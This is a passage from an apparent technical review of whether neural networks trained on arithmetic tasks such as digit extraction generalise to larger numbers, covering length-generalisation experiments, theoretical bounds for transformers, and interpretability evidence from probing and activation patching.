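*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) later used more complicated generators with moduli up to 2²², about 4.2 million. For moduli of 2²⁰ and above, training succeeded only when it included data from smaller moduli. Training on smaller moduli can therefore help a network learn larger ones, but this is not evidence that it could handle the larger ones without training on them.

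### Longer sums and products

Most tests beyond the trained range measure length generalisation, meaning correct performance on sequences longer than those used in training. Researchers have mainly studied it with addition and multiplication. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that transformers usually generalise to two to three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. These results depended on special input formats or position encodings.

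Hu and colleagues, whose Leave-Square-Out tests are described above, extended the length of the numbers models could add by giving the models the rules of addition. In their method, rule-following fine-tuning, each prompt contains a program for adding two numbers digit by digit. The model learns to quote each rule as it applies it and to write out the updated values.

GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on only 100 examples with one to five digits, got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right, averaged over five runs. Llama-2-7B, which needed far more examples, reached 91.1% on nine-digit sums. With a scratchpad, which shows the steps but not the rules, it scored below 40%.

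Most of the remaining errors were small slips. The models always selected the right rule but sometimes carried it out wrongly, for instance by removing two digits from the end of a list instead of one. These slips became more common as the numbers grew longer, so a model can follow a general procedure and still be less accurate on longer numbers.

The five-digit limit applies only to the fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 had probably seen longer sums in its earlier training, and it already got 46.2% of 15-digit sums right when answering directly. The prompt also supplied the procedure, so the test measured how well the models followed it, not whether they could discover it from examples. Darade and Thorat's network has to learn its own method and answer without writing out any steps.

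Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, went much further by extending the training data in small steps. They trained a six-layer transformer without position embeddings on sums of one to 16 digits, written from right to left. The network then generated answers to sums one digit longer, which they added to the data for further training. Repeating this process brought its accuracy close to perfect at 100 digits.

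By the time the network added 100-digit numbers, it had trained on its own answers at lengths between 16 and 100 digits, so the result does not show that a network trained only on 16-digit sums could do the same. It was given correct answers only for sums of up to 16 digits, however, so each new length was still a small extrapolation. Lee and colleagues found that on harder tasks, such as multiplication, errors built up unless they filtered the network's answers, for example by taking a majority vote.

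The same approach would have a problem with digit extraction. A network could extend its range from 999 to 1,099, then to 1,199, and so on. But the correct answer at position 3 in base 16 is 00 for every number up to 4,095, so even if the network made no mistakes, its own answers in that range would contain no example of a nonzero digit there.

Addition is also easier to extend to longer numbers than digit extraction, because every column of a sum follows the same rule and a network can reuse what it has learned in a new column. In base conversion, each decimal place affects the digits in the new base differently. In base 16, for instance, 400 has the digits 1, 9 and 0, while 4,000 has the digits 15, 10 and 0. Success at adding longer numbers is therefore weak evidence that a similar network could extract digits from them.

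For multiplication, systems that learn the individual steps extrapolate furthest beyond their training lengths. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes models that write out their work and use an external tool. One was Mamba, a state-space model, which processes a sequence by updating an internal state. It was trained on problems with up to 20 digits in the first number, and its performance held up to 1,000 digits, the longest tested. State-space models generally handled longer problems better than the transformers in the comparison.

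In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a neural cellular automaton to multiply binary numbers. The network has only 321 weights and updates every cell of a grid from the cells around it. After training on numbers of two to six digits, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 digits without an error. Training was stable across ten seeds.

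The result depended heavily on the input and the training. Wei laid out the products of all pairs of digits on a grid, so the network only had to combine them. Wei trained the network on single steps of the correct procedure, and the network then repeated its step until the grid stopped changing. For numbers longer than 16 binary digits, Wei tested 50 pairs at each length. Getting all 50 right is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence.

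Transformers given the same grid learned the single steps perfectly but fell to 0% beyond the training lengths. Wei attributes this to attention, which spreads its weight over all the cells and so behaves differently on a larger grid, where the transformers could not repeat the step reliably.

The table compares these results by how far they went beyond the training length. The ratios are calculated.

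| Study | Longest training input | Longest tested input | Ratio | What training or the prompt supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 5 digits | 15 digits (over 95% at 12) | 3 | The full procedure |
| Lee and colleagues | 16 digits with correct answers | 100 digits | 6 | The network's own answers at the lengths in between |
| *To Infinity and Beyond* | 20 digits in the first number | 1,000 digits | 50 | Worked steps and an external tool |
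| Wei | 6 binary digits | 4,096 binary digits | 683 | The correct result of each step |

The two largest ratios come from systems that trained on the steps of the calculation and could take more steps for longer inputs. Darade and Thorat's network trained only on questions and answers, and it uses ten layers to produce each output character, however large the number is. So none of the four results shows what their network would do with 4,096.

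Each success also covers only a finite range of numbers. A network that extracted digits correctly up to 9,999 would have handled numbers about ten times larger than those in training, but it could still fail at 10,000. Networks trained from different seeds can also generalise differently, as the two groups of sorting networks described earlier did on longer sequences, so researchers should report results for each seed separately.

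A model that works on very long numbers can still fail on short ones. The Neural GPU, an earlier type of neural cellular automaton, learned binary addition and multiplication from questions and answers alone, and some versions worked on numbers with 2,000 digits. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, only a few seeds and training settings produced such models, and every trained model failed on some highly regular inputs with just a few digits.

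For digit extraction, regular inputs of this kind would include the powers of each base and the numbers just below them, such as 2,401 and 2,400 for base 7. A random sample would contain few of them, so researchers would have to add them deliberately.

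## Whether finite tests can establish unbounded generalisation

However well researchers choose their test questions, a method that passes could still fail just beyond the largest number tested.

### A rival for every finite test

Let g be a function that equals digit extraction up to 999 and returns 0 for every larger number:

g(N, B, D) = floor(N / B^D) mod B if N ≤ 999, and 0 if N > 999

This alternative to digit extraction answers every query in the trained range correctly, so only queries about larger numbers can distinguish the two. The earlier query about position 3 of 4,096 in base 16 distinguishes them, but queries about the other three positions do not, because both give the correct answer, 0.

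Testing up to 9,999 would rule out g, but not a similar function that returns 0 only above 9,999. More generally, if the largest number in a finite test is M, a function that is correct up to M and returns 0 above it will pass. So will a function that is wrong at only one untested number.

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a well-known version of this argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who had never added numbers as large as 57. He then defined an operation, "quus", that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All of that person's past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus, so Kripke asked what makes it true that the person meant plus. The question about a network is narrower. Its weights already determine its answer to every input it can take, so the only uncertainty is the researcher's, about the answers they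 haven't seen.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, prove a general form of the argument for functions that map strings of 0s and 1s to yes or no. The learner receives the correct output for every string up to some length. If two candidate functions agree on all those strings but differ on a longer one, the data cannot distinguish them, and the learner's output on the longer string will be wrong for one of them.

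The learner can still succeed eventually. Chen and colleagues adapt a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, in which the learner goes through a fixed list of programs and picks the first that fits all the answers so far. Each wrong program ahead of the first correct one fails on some string, so once the training strings are long enough, the learner picks a correct program and keeps it. But it may be unable to detect when this has happened. To confirm that it has succeeded, it would need a training length at which only one function in the class still fits. Even the class of all finite sets of strings has no such length, because the set could always contain another string longer than any in training.

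### What has to be assumed

The argument depends on treating every function as a candidate. A transformer of fixed size cannot compute every function, and training finds some functions much more readily than others. A finite test would be enough if researchers could establish three things:

1. The correct function and the network's function both belong to a known class.
2. Neither is more complex than a known limit.
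3. The two agree on every input up to a length that depends on the class and the limit.

For some classes, the required length is short. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Chen and colleagues show that if two automata with at most c states each agree on all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols, they agree on every string.

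A finite automaton can do part of digit extraction, such as checking whether a binary number's ones digit in base 7 is 5. It keeps track of the remainder r after division by 7. When it reads the next binary digit b, it replaces r with (2r + b) mod 7, so it needs only seven states. If researchers knew that a system worked like an automaton with at most seven states, correct answers on every binary string of up to 12 digits would prove it correct for numbers of every length. There are about 8,000 such strings, including those with leading zeros, and they cover the numbers up to 4,095.

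A rival that failed only above 4,095 would need more than seven states, because it would also have to track the number's size. But testing the system's answers cannot show how many states it has, so that has to be learned from its design or from an analysis of its internals.

A weaker assumption is that training favours simple solutions. The formula for digit extraction looks simpler than g, because g adds an exception. However, simplicity depends on the language used to describe the solution. In a transformer, the table of 77 stored powers described earlier might take fewer weights than a method for computing B^D for any B and D. A preference for simple networks could then favour the bounded solution.

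### Why some bounds cannot be computed

Much of the theory about transformers uses C-RASP, or Counting RASP, a variant of a programming language that researchers designed to describe what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program reads a string and answers yes or no. At each position, it can:

- check which symbol is there
- count the positions so far that meet a condition
- add or subtract such counts and compare the result with a fixed number
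- combine conditions with "and" and "not"

A C-RASP program can, for example, check whether a string has more a's than b's by subtracting one count from the other. A condition inside a count can contain another count, and each level of nesting corresponds to a transformer layer. C-RASP programs accept exactly the same sets of strings as transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

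Rivals like g are easy to write in C-RASP. Adding the condition "the string has at most n symbols" turns any program into one that rejects all longer strings. The added length is mainly n written in binary, which takes 20 digits for a limit of one million. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a much weaker fragment of C-RASP contains such a cut-off version of every C-RASP program. The limits on what these programs can express therefore do not exclude the rivals, so researchers also have to limit program size.

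A length-generalisation bound assigns a string length to each limit on program size. Any two programs within the limit that agree on all strings up to that length agree on every string. A sufficient length always exists because there are only finitely many programs of each size. The bound is computable if a single algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for any size limit.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that C-RASP has no computable bound, even with only two levels of counting. Their proof has three steps:

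1. Suppose the bound were computable. A computer could then decide whether a given C-RASP program accepts any string at all. It would work out the sufficient length and check every string up to that length. If the program rejected all of them, it would reject every string.
2. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. The number of times a letter occurs in the string gives the value of a variable.
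3. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. This was Hilbert's tenth problem. The computer in step 1 therefore cannot exist, and neither can the computable bound.

The hardest part of step 2 is multiplication, because C-RASP counts from the start of the string and cannot restart a count for each block. Yang and colleagues solve this with a second set of letters. The string below stands for 2 × 3 = 6, with capitals for the second set and spaces added for reading:

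`xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`

There are two x's, three y's and six z's. At each y, the program checks that the number of z's so far exceeds the number of Z's by the number of x's. At each Y, it checks that the two counts are equal. The capitals bring the difference back to zero, so the program can verify that every block has two z's without counting from the start of the block.

The theorem implies that the sufficient length grows faster with program size than any function a computer can calculate, so no general rule can determine when a transformer of this kind has been given long enough examples. This result applies to the class as a whole. A particular transformer could still be correct at every length, and researchers might be able to prove this from its weights.

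### Bounds for more limited transformers

Yang and colleagues also found a fragment of C-RASP that does have a computable bound. It allows sums of counts but no subtraction, so a program can check whether an input has at least 50 a's but not whether it has more a's than b's. The fragment is equivalent to transformers that round their numbers inside attention too. These transformers are closer to real networks, which run on fixed-precision hardware.

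For this fragment, the string length that is sufficient for testing grows exponentially with the size of the program, and a simple example shows why no general bound can be much lower. A program that accepts only strings of exactly one million a's needs about 20 binary digits to state the number, but no string of fewer than one million a's can distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. Similarly, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can be built to accept only strings with at least 2^p a's, which is about 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

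Checking every string up to an exponential length would require a doubly exponential number of strings. Zetzsche and colleagues reduced this to an exponential number. They proved that the strings that distinguish two programs can be highly repetitive, so a short description of the form "repeat this block k times" can specify each one. A learner therefore needs only the strings with short descriptions.

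Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider two transformers with fixed precision and no position information, one that computes the target function and one that has learned from examples. They show that if the two give exactly the same outputs on every string up to a length C, their outputs match on every string. They derive C directly from the dimensions of the networks.

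The proof uses an automaton that reads a string and detects whether the two transformers have disagreed. With fixed precision, this automaton can never return to a state it has left. Any symbol that leaves the state unchanged can be deleted without affecting the result. So if the transformers disagree on a long string, they also disagree on one with no more symbols than the longest possible chain of state changes. C is an upper limit on the length of that chain.

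Henry and colleagues give two formulas for C and use whichever is smaller. One is the number of ways to choose s items from rL + s, where s is the number of different symbols, L is the number of layers in the learned network and r is a constant that depends on the precision. The other grows in proportion to the number of layers but exponentially with the number of vector entries in each attention head.

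Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, study networks with one or two layers and some position information. Their one-layer theorem requires position vectors to repeat with a fixed period and limits any other use of position to nearby symbols. To compare two networks on a long string, they construct a shorter string on which each network gives nearly the same output as it does on the long one. If the networks agree to within an error ε on short strings, they therefore agree to within a fixed multiple of ε on all strings. The networks could still choose different digits when the two most likely answers have nearly equal probabilities.

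The one-layer bound grows with the size of the weights, the repeat period, the number of symbols and 1/ε, and has a separate term that is exponential in the precision. The two-layer theorem assumes unlimited precision, and its bound can be exponential in the size of the first layer's weights. This theorem is compatible with the impossibility result for two-level C-RASP because, as Yang and colleagues explain, Izzo and colleagues require each layer's output to change gradually with its input, whereas C-RASP programs seem to need abrupt changes.

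The table applies the formulas to the digit-extraction network, which has 10 layers, 15 symbols and 32 vector entries per attention head. The results indicate only scale, because the network uses learned position embeddings and none of the theorems covers it.

| Formula | Assumed values | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Izzo and colleagues, one layer, without the precision term | ε = 0.1, all other quantities and the unstated constant set to 1 | 1.1 billion |
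| Henry and colleagues, from layers and symbols | r = 1 | 3.3 million |
| Same formula | r = 256 | About 10^39 |
| Henry and colleagues, from vector sizes | r = 1 and 256 possible values for each number in the network | More than 10^83 |

A test that must cover every string can't use any of these lengths, because even at 13 symbols there are about 2 × 10^15 strings. Henry and colleagues say their theory predicts how the requirements grow, not realistic values for a particular network. They also prove a version for random strings, in which a low error rate at a sufficient training length guarantees an error rate less than three times as high at every greater length. Because this error rate is an average, it could hide complete failure on a rare type of input, as in the long Collatz step described earlier.

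Their experiments suggest the bounds are pessimistic in at least one respect. They trained ordinary transformers on three families of tasks and kept only the runs with perfect training accuracy. Tasks that require a larger network needed longer training strings, as the theory predicts. But the size of the network they trained had relatively little effect on the length needed, even though both formulas include it.

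### A task these transformers cannot fully solve

The theorem by Henry and colleagues assumes that some transformer of the given kind computes the target function. This assumption is false for digit extraction with decimal numbers of any length. In base 3, the ones digits of 1, 11, 111 and 1,111 are 1, 2, 0 and 1, and the cycle continues as more 1s are added. Their automaton never returns to a state it has left, so as it reads more 1s, it must eventually stay in one state and give the same answer for every longer number of this form.

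A fixed-precision transformer without position information can therefore solve digit extraction only up to some length. Even if it were perfect on all numbers below 1,000, it would still fail on some longer numbers. The argument does not apply to networks that use position information, more precision for longer inputs, or written intermediate steps.

This part of the task is closely related to PARITY, a standard problem in which a network must decide whether a string has an even number of a's. For numbers written only with 0s and 1s, the ones digit in base 3 is the number of 1s modulo 3. In many experiments, transformers trained on PARITY have failed on longer strings.

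Zetzsche and colleagues discuss a bounded version of PARITY that accepts only strings with an even number of a's and at most k of them. C-RASP can express this language for every k, so by the usual theory transformers should be able to learn it, but they fail to generalise to longer strings even with k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues attribute this failure to program size. Their program for bounded PARITY grows polynomially with k, so their upper limit on the number of training strings needed is exponential in k. Checking only whether there are more than k a's takes a much smaller program, and transformers generalise much better on that task. A network may therefore need too many examples to learn a solution that it could represent.

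### What "unbounded" can mean with 13 positions

Darade and Thorat's network has only 13 positions, so it has no unbounded behaviour to test. Longer inputs would need new position embeddings, and researchers would have to choose values for them. Random values could make the network fail for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, while training the new embeddings would produce a different network. A claim that the network generalises without limit must therefore be about a procedure that would still work if someone extended the input format.

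Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) define unbounded generalisation in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* using a series of networks. The network for length n has room for n symbols and must match the target function on all inputs up to length n/2. Generalisation is unbounded if, from some n onwards, every network in the series also matches the function on all inputs up to length n.

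Huang and colleagues prove that this happens if a single "limit transformer", a mathematical construction with room for infinitely many symbols, can compute the target function at every length. As in the one-layer theorem described above, the limit transformer's position vectors must repeat, and any other use of position must depend only on the distance between nearby symbols.

The theorem also assumes that each network fits its training examples exactly while nearly minimising a measure of complexity, which includes a penalty for attention that depends on the positions of distant symbols. Ordinary training has no such penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues also require the network to use positions in the same way wherever the input starts. Darade and Thorat's six field orders encourage this to some extent,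 but by calculation the number field starts at only four different positions.

For digit extraction, the series could include a network with room for six-digit numbers that trains on numbers of up to three digits, then one with room for eight digits that trains on up to four, and so on. Success at several sizes would provide evidence about the training method that a single network cannot. It would not be proof, because the theorem does not give the size from which all later networks succeed. Researchers would also have to show first that a limit transformer can compute the task.

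### Larger bases in a prompt of the same length

The theorems described here concern longer strings, but a larger base does not always make the prompt longer. The bases 30 and 37, for example, are both written with two characters. A theorem that requires agreement on every string up to a certain length therefore already requires the network to be correct in base 37, so it cannot be used to infer success in base 37 from success in bases 2 to 30.

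Izzo and colleagues give an example that shows why familiar and unfamiliar inputs must be linked in some way. If short and long strings have no symbols in common, training on the short ones cannot guarantee anything about performance on the long ones. Base 37 is a milder case, since the characters 3 and 7 both appear in training, but none of the theorems' assumptions connects bases by their numerical values.

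With a fixed prompt length, researchers do not need such a theorem, because they can test every input. The existing format allows numbers up to 999, bases from 2 to 99 and digit positions from 0 to 9, which makes 980,000 queries in the standard field order. Darade and Thorat used about 12% of these for training and testing. Another 690,000 have bases from 31 to 99, and the remaining 170,372 are for positions further beyond the leading digit, where the answer is always 00.

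A perfect score on all 980,000 inputs would prove that the network performs digit extraction correctly throughout this format. It would not cover base 100, which needs a third character. To make a claim about bases of any size, researchers would have to let the base field grow, which would make inputs with larger bases longer. The answer field would also have to grow, because a digit in base 101 can be as large as 100.

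## What the network's internals show about its method

Test answers do not always show which method a network uses, so researchers also look inside the network. They cannot read a method directly from millions of weights, so they measure the vectors the network produces while it answers, or change some of those vectors and observe the effect. Darade and Thorat did both with their digit-extraction network.

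A network that followed the task's formula step by step would produce values that researchers could look for in its internals. For position 1 of 255 in base 16, these would be 16 for B^D, 15.94 for N / B^D, 15 after rounding down and 15 as the final remainder.

### Reading quantities from activations

A linear probe estimates a quantity from one of the network's activation vectors. It multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Researchers fit the coefficients on some examples and score the estimates on others, without changing the network. The score, R², is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

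Darade and Thorat fitted probes at every named position in the prompt and after every layer. The table shows their best results, with layers numbered from 0.

| Quantity | Best R² | Where | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | The digit after the D marker, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D, before or after rounding down | 0.96 | The digit after the D marker, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| The answer | 0.94 | The first answer character, layer 9 | 0.33 |

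The last column gives the score of a linear baseline that receives only the three input numbers. Estimates from the network's vectors are much better, and the scores for the quantities peak in the order the formula would compute them. These results are consistent with a network that carries out the formula in stages.

However, many of the quantities could also be decoded from untrained networks with random weights. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one for B^D, but at most 33% of the gap for the quotient at the same token. Much of the quotient's high score therefore comes from the network's structure and the way the inputs are written.

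Predicting B^D was also a fairly easy task for a probe. The questions used for probing contain at most ten bases and, by calculation, at most 58 combinations of a base and a digit position. Since Darade and Thorat divided these questions at random, almost every combination would appear in both the fitting and the scoring examples. A probe with 384 coefficients might score well by fitting a separate value for each combination. Fitting the probe on nine bases and scoring it on the tenth would test whether the vectors represent powers in a way that extends to a new base.

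Gomezjurado Gonzalez found a clearer case, in her Collatz networks, of a property that can be decoded even if the network has not learned it. She trained classifiers to read properties of the input number n from the encoder's final vectors, then repeated this with an untrained encoder and with the raw input digits. For a network using base 8, the classifiers recovered n mod 16 with 100% accuracy in all three cases. The last two base-8 digits determine this remainder, so a classifier can recover it from any vectors that preserve those digits.

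The leading digit of the result, which can depend on many input digits, could be predicted with 61% accuracy from the raw digits, 85% from the untrained encoder and 99.5% from the trained one. Accuracy differed between the trained and untrained encoders only for properties that combine several digits. In digit extraction, N mod 25 would therefore be a poor test of learning, because it depends only on the last two decimal digits.

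A stricter test is whether a new decoder can use the encoder's vectors. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze an encoder and trained a new decoder on 1,000 numbers. The decoder reached 96% accuracy with the trained encoder and 27% with a random one, but with 50,000 training numbers it was nearly perfect with either. The trained encoder had therefore learned useful features, but a decoder with enough data did not need them.

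### Replacing what one token sends to the output

A probe can show that a vector contains a quantity, but the network may not use it. Patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the network on a source question and a donor question, then rerun the source question with one internal signal replaced by its value from the donor run. If the network now gives the donor question's answer, that signal controls the difference between the two answers.

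Darade and Thorat patched the signal that the output positions read from the digit after the D marker. In the standard prompt, this digit comes after the number and the base. Information in a decoder moves only forwards, so nothing earlier in the prompt can depend on the requested position. The network could therefore compute B^D or the quotient only at this digit or at the output positions.

A worked example shows how patching distinguishes the possibilities. The source question asks for the digit at position 1 of 255 in base 16, which is 15. Each row changes one part of the donor question, and the last three columns give the answer expected if the network used the patched signal and took everything else from the source question.

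| Donor question | Donor's answer | Signal carries only D | Signal carries B^D | Signal carries the quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 447 in base 16, position 1 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| 255 in base 12, position 1 | 09 | 15 | 05 | 05 |
| 255 in base 16, position 2 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |

The value 05 in the second row is not the answer to either question. It comes from rounding 255 / 12 down to 21, which the network would still divide by the source's base, 16, leaving a remainder of 5.

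The results are consistent with the token passing only D, the requested position, to the output positions. When the donor differed only in its number or only in its base, all three networks gave the source's answer every time. When the donor differed only in the requested position, 99.84% of answers followed the donor and none followed the source. The output positions therefore did not use B^D or the quotient from that token, even though a probe could decode both there.

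The output positions read most of this information early. Darade and Thorat blocked the connection in selected layers and measured accuracy:

| Layers blocked | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

With every layer blocked, the network can use the number and the base but not the position, so it must give the same answer to every query about a given number-base pair. Getting one query right per pair would give an accuracy of about 24%, and repeated digits would raise it, so 32% is plausible.

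Patching only layer 1 made an average of 68% of answers follow the donor, with a range of 43% to 81% across the three networks. Layer 1 matters most for passing on the position, but other layers contribute.

### Where the number, base and position meet

Darade and Thorat then searched for circuits, sets of connections that are enough to do most of the task. They worked backwards from the output, blocking the connections between tokens one at a time and keeping those whose removal clearly lowered accuracy. The resulting circuits used about 28% of the possible connections between tokens and scored 93.40% on the test questions.

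In these circuits, the number, base and position reach the output mostly by separate paths and combine there. Changing the thresholds for keeping a connection did not reveal a stable path that combined them earlier. Of the 18 connections found across the three networks, 17 appeared in all three. The search does not rule out other connections that could do the task, and the circuits lose about six percentage points of accuracy.

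This evidence counts against one method, in which the network computes the quotient at the position digit and then sends it to the output. The network could still follow the formula at the output positions. Most of the position information arrives by layer 1, which leaves several layers to compute a power, divide and take a remainder. Darade and Thorat did not break down this final calculation and do not claim that the network never carries out the formula.

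The patching results are also compatible with a bounded solution, such as looking up a stored value of 16² at the output instead of multiplying 16 by 16. Either method would need the number, base and position as inputs, would pass on the position separately from the other two, and would give the same answers below 1,000. The methods differ in how they obtain 16², and that part of the calculation remains unexplained.

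### A complete mechanism for a finite task

An earlier study described a network's arithmetic in much more detail. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. They found that it represents numbers as angles, so that addition becomes rotation around a circle. The method has three steps:

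1. Convert a and b into the sines and cosines of w × a and w × b, where w is 2πk / 113 and k is a whole number.
2. Combine these into the sine and cosine of w × (a + b), using standard trigonometric identities.
3. Give each possible answer c a score based on cos(w × (a + b − c)), and choose the highest.

The cosine is exactly 1 when c is the correct answer. The network repeats this with five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. By calculation, with k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. With all five values weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, while the correct answer scores 5.

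Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output scores made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else made them better. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which left accuracy unchanged. These tests show that the network depends on the quantities in the explanation, which decoding alone does not show.

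The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, with no larger numbers to test, and a correct mechanism covers all of them. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Beyond those test results, the mechanism explains how the network produces its answers.

The network's method is still specific to addition modulo 113. It has no symbol for 113, and its frequencies are multiples of 2π / 113, so the same weights would not add correctly modulo 127. Finding the method in one network also doesn't mean that others will learn it. Hu and colleagues' small networks gave wrong answers in parts of the addition table modulo 59 when a square of pairs was missing from training.

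### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Large language models seem to do some arithmetic less systematically. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four pretrained models, mainly Llama3-8B, on questions with two numbers. They found neurons that respond to narrow patterns and raise the scores of matching answers. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number.

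Each neuron only makes some answers more likely, and the correct answer usually receives the most combined support. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of them to a recognisable type of rule. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

To test the account, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on questions that matched the corresponding rule fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other questions. If each answer depends on several overlapping rules, removing one should cause only a partial drop.

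Such rules could also extract digits within a limited range of numbers. One rule might raise the score of 1 at position 2 in base 16 for numbers from 256 to 511, and another might raise the score of 15 for numbers just below a multiple of 16. Enough of these rules would cover every number up to 999 without the network calculating 16², but rules tied to ranges below 1,000 would not help with 4,096.

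Darade and Thorat did not test for such rules at the output positions. The findings on language models may not apply to the digit-extraction network, because those models receive a number such as 226 as a single token, while the network receives each digit separately. Nikankin and colleagues say that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions.

The language model's errors were not easy to predict from which rules applied. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the questions it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. The main difference was that these neurons supported the correct answer slightly less when the model was wrong. Predicting an error therefore requires knowing how strong each rule is as well as which rules apply.

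### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have recently begun to test whether internal evidence predicts how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. The closest parallel to the digit-extraction problem is in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), who trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. Every sequence in the training data was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting.

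All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, but they differed on sequences such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Some models accepted these sequences and others rejected them. A third group classified them by the first bracket alone, a rule that would have produced many errors on familiar sequences.

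Attention patterns on familiar sequences helped predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. Models with an attention head that tracked nesting violations usually rejected the badly nested sequences. However, some of these heads worked against the rule they predicted, and switching off the models' learned attention patterns made the models follow that rule more often. An attention head can therefore help predict which rule a model follows without helping the model follow it.

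The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The same could be true of digit extraction. Darade and Thorat made all their interventions on numbers below 1,000, and a connection that hardly matters there could matter at 4,096. Predictions based on Li and colleagues' approach would also need many trained networks whose behaviour on larger numbers is already known, and three are too few.

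Other studies predict whether individual answers will be right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, checked whether a language model still used a known internal variable after the question was changed. In one task, the model judged whether a price lay between two limits, and the change was a different currency format. They scored each prediction method on how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The internal check scored 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence.

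In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to sums written in words. In 13 language models, they identified the 1% of units that contributed most to sums written in digits, then measured how much the same units contributed to sums such as "forty-four plus twenty-two". The method predicts failure better than success, because the answer was almost always wrong when the contribution was low but only more likely, not certain, to be right when it was high.

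Both studies changed the wording, language or format of a question but did not test a larger range of numbers. De Varda and colleagues also note that their circuits show which units a model uses but not what those units compute. A network could use the same units for 999 and 4,096 and still get 4,096 wrong, for example because those units store only powers below 1,000.

Circuits can also help to compare whole models. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ranked 48 image classifiers by how consistent their circuits' structure was across image styles. The ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles. A similar comparison could help to choose between digit-extraction networks, but it would not predict a network's answer to a particular question.

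### What would predict the answer for 4,096

To predict the digit at position 3 of 4,096 in base 16, researchers would need an account of a network with a longer input format. If that network used the formula, the account would have to show four things:

1. **The number's value.** The network treats the 4 in 4,096 as 4,000 and combines it with the other digits as it does in smaller numbers.
2. **The power.** The network can compute 16³ from 16 and 3, or has stored 4,096 as the value for that base and position.
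3. **The comparison.** The network can tell that 4,096 has reached 16³ while 4,095 has not. By calculation, this requires quotients about 4.6 times more precise than any power below 1,000 does. The most demanding power in the original range is 30², or 900.
4. **The final choice.** No other rule overrides the result, such as one that always answers 00 for position 3 in base 16.

The patching results establish none of these, because they show only which inputs reach the output and by what route. To test the second point, researchers could find the signal for 16² at the output and replace it with the one for 17². If the answers then changed as the formula predicts, the network would be using the power. Researchers would still have to trace how the network produces that signal to learn whether it computes the power or retrieves it.

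A detailed account should also predict specific mistakes. The table gives the calculated answers for positions 3, 2, 1 and 0 in base 16, assuming every other step works correctly.

| What the account finds | Answers for 4,096 | Answers for 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step extends to larger numbers | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 7, 7, 0 |
| The network ignores the thousands digit | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| It has no power above 999 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 7, 7, 0 |
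| It takes no remainder at position 2 | 1, 16, 0, 0 | 1, 23, 7, 0 |
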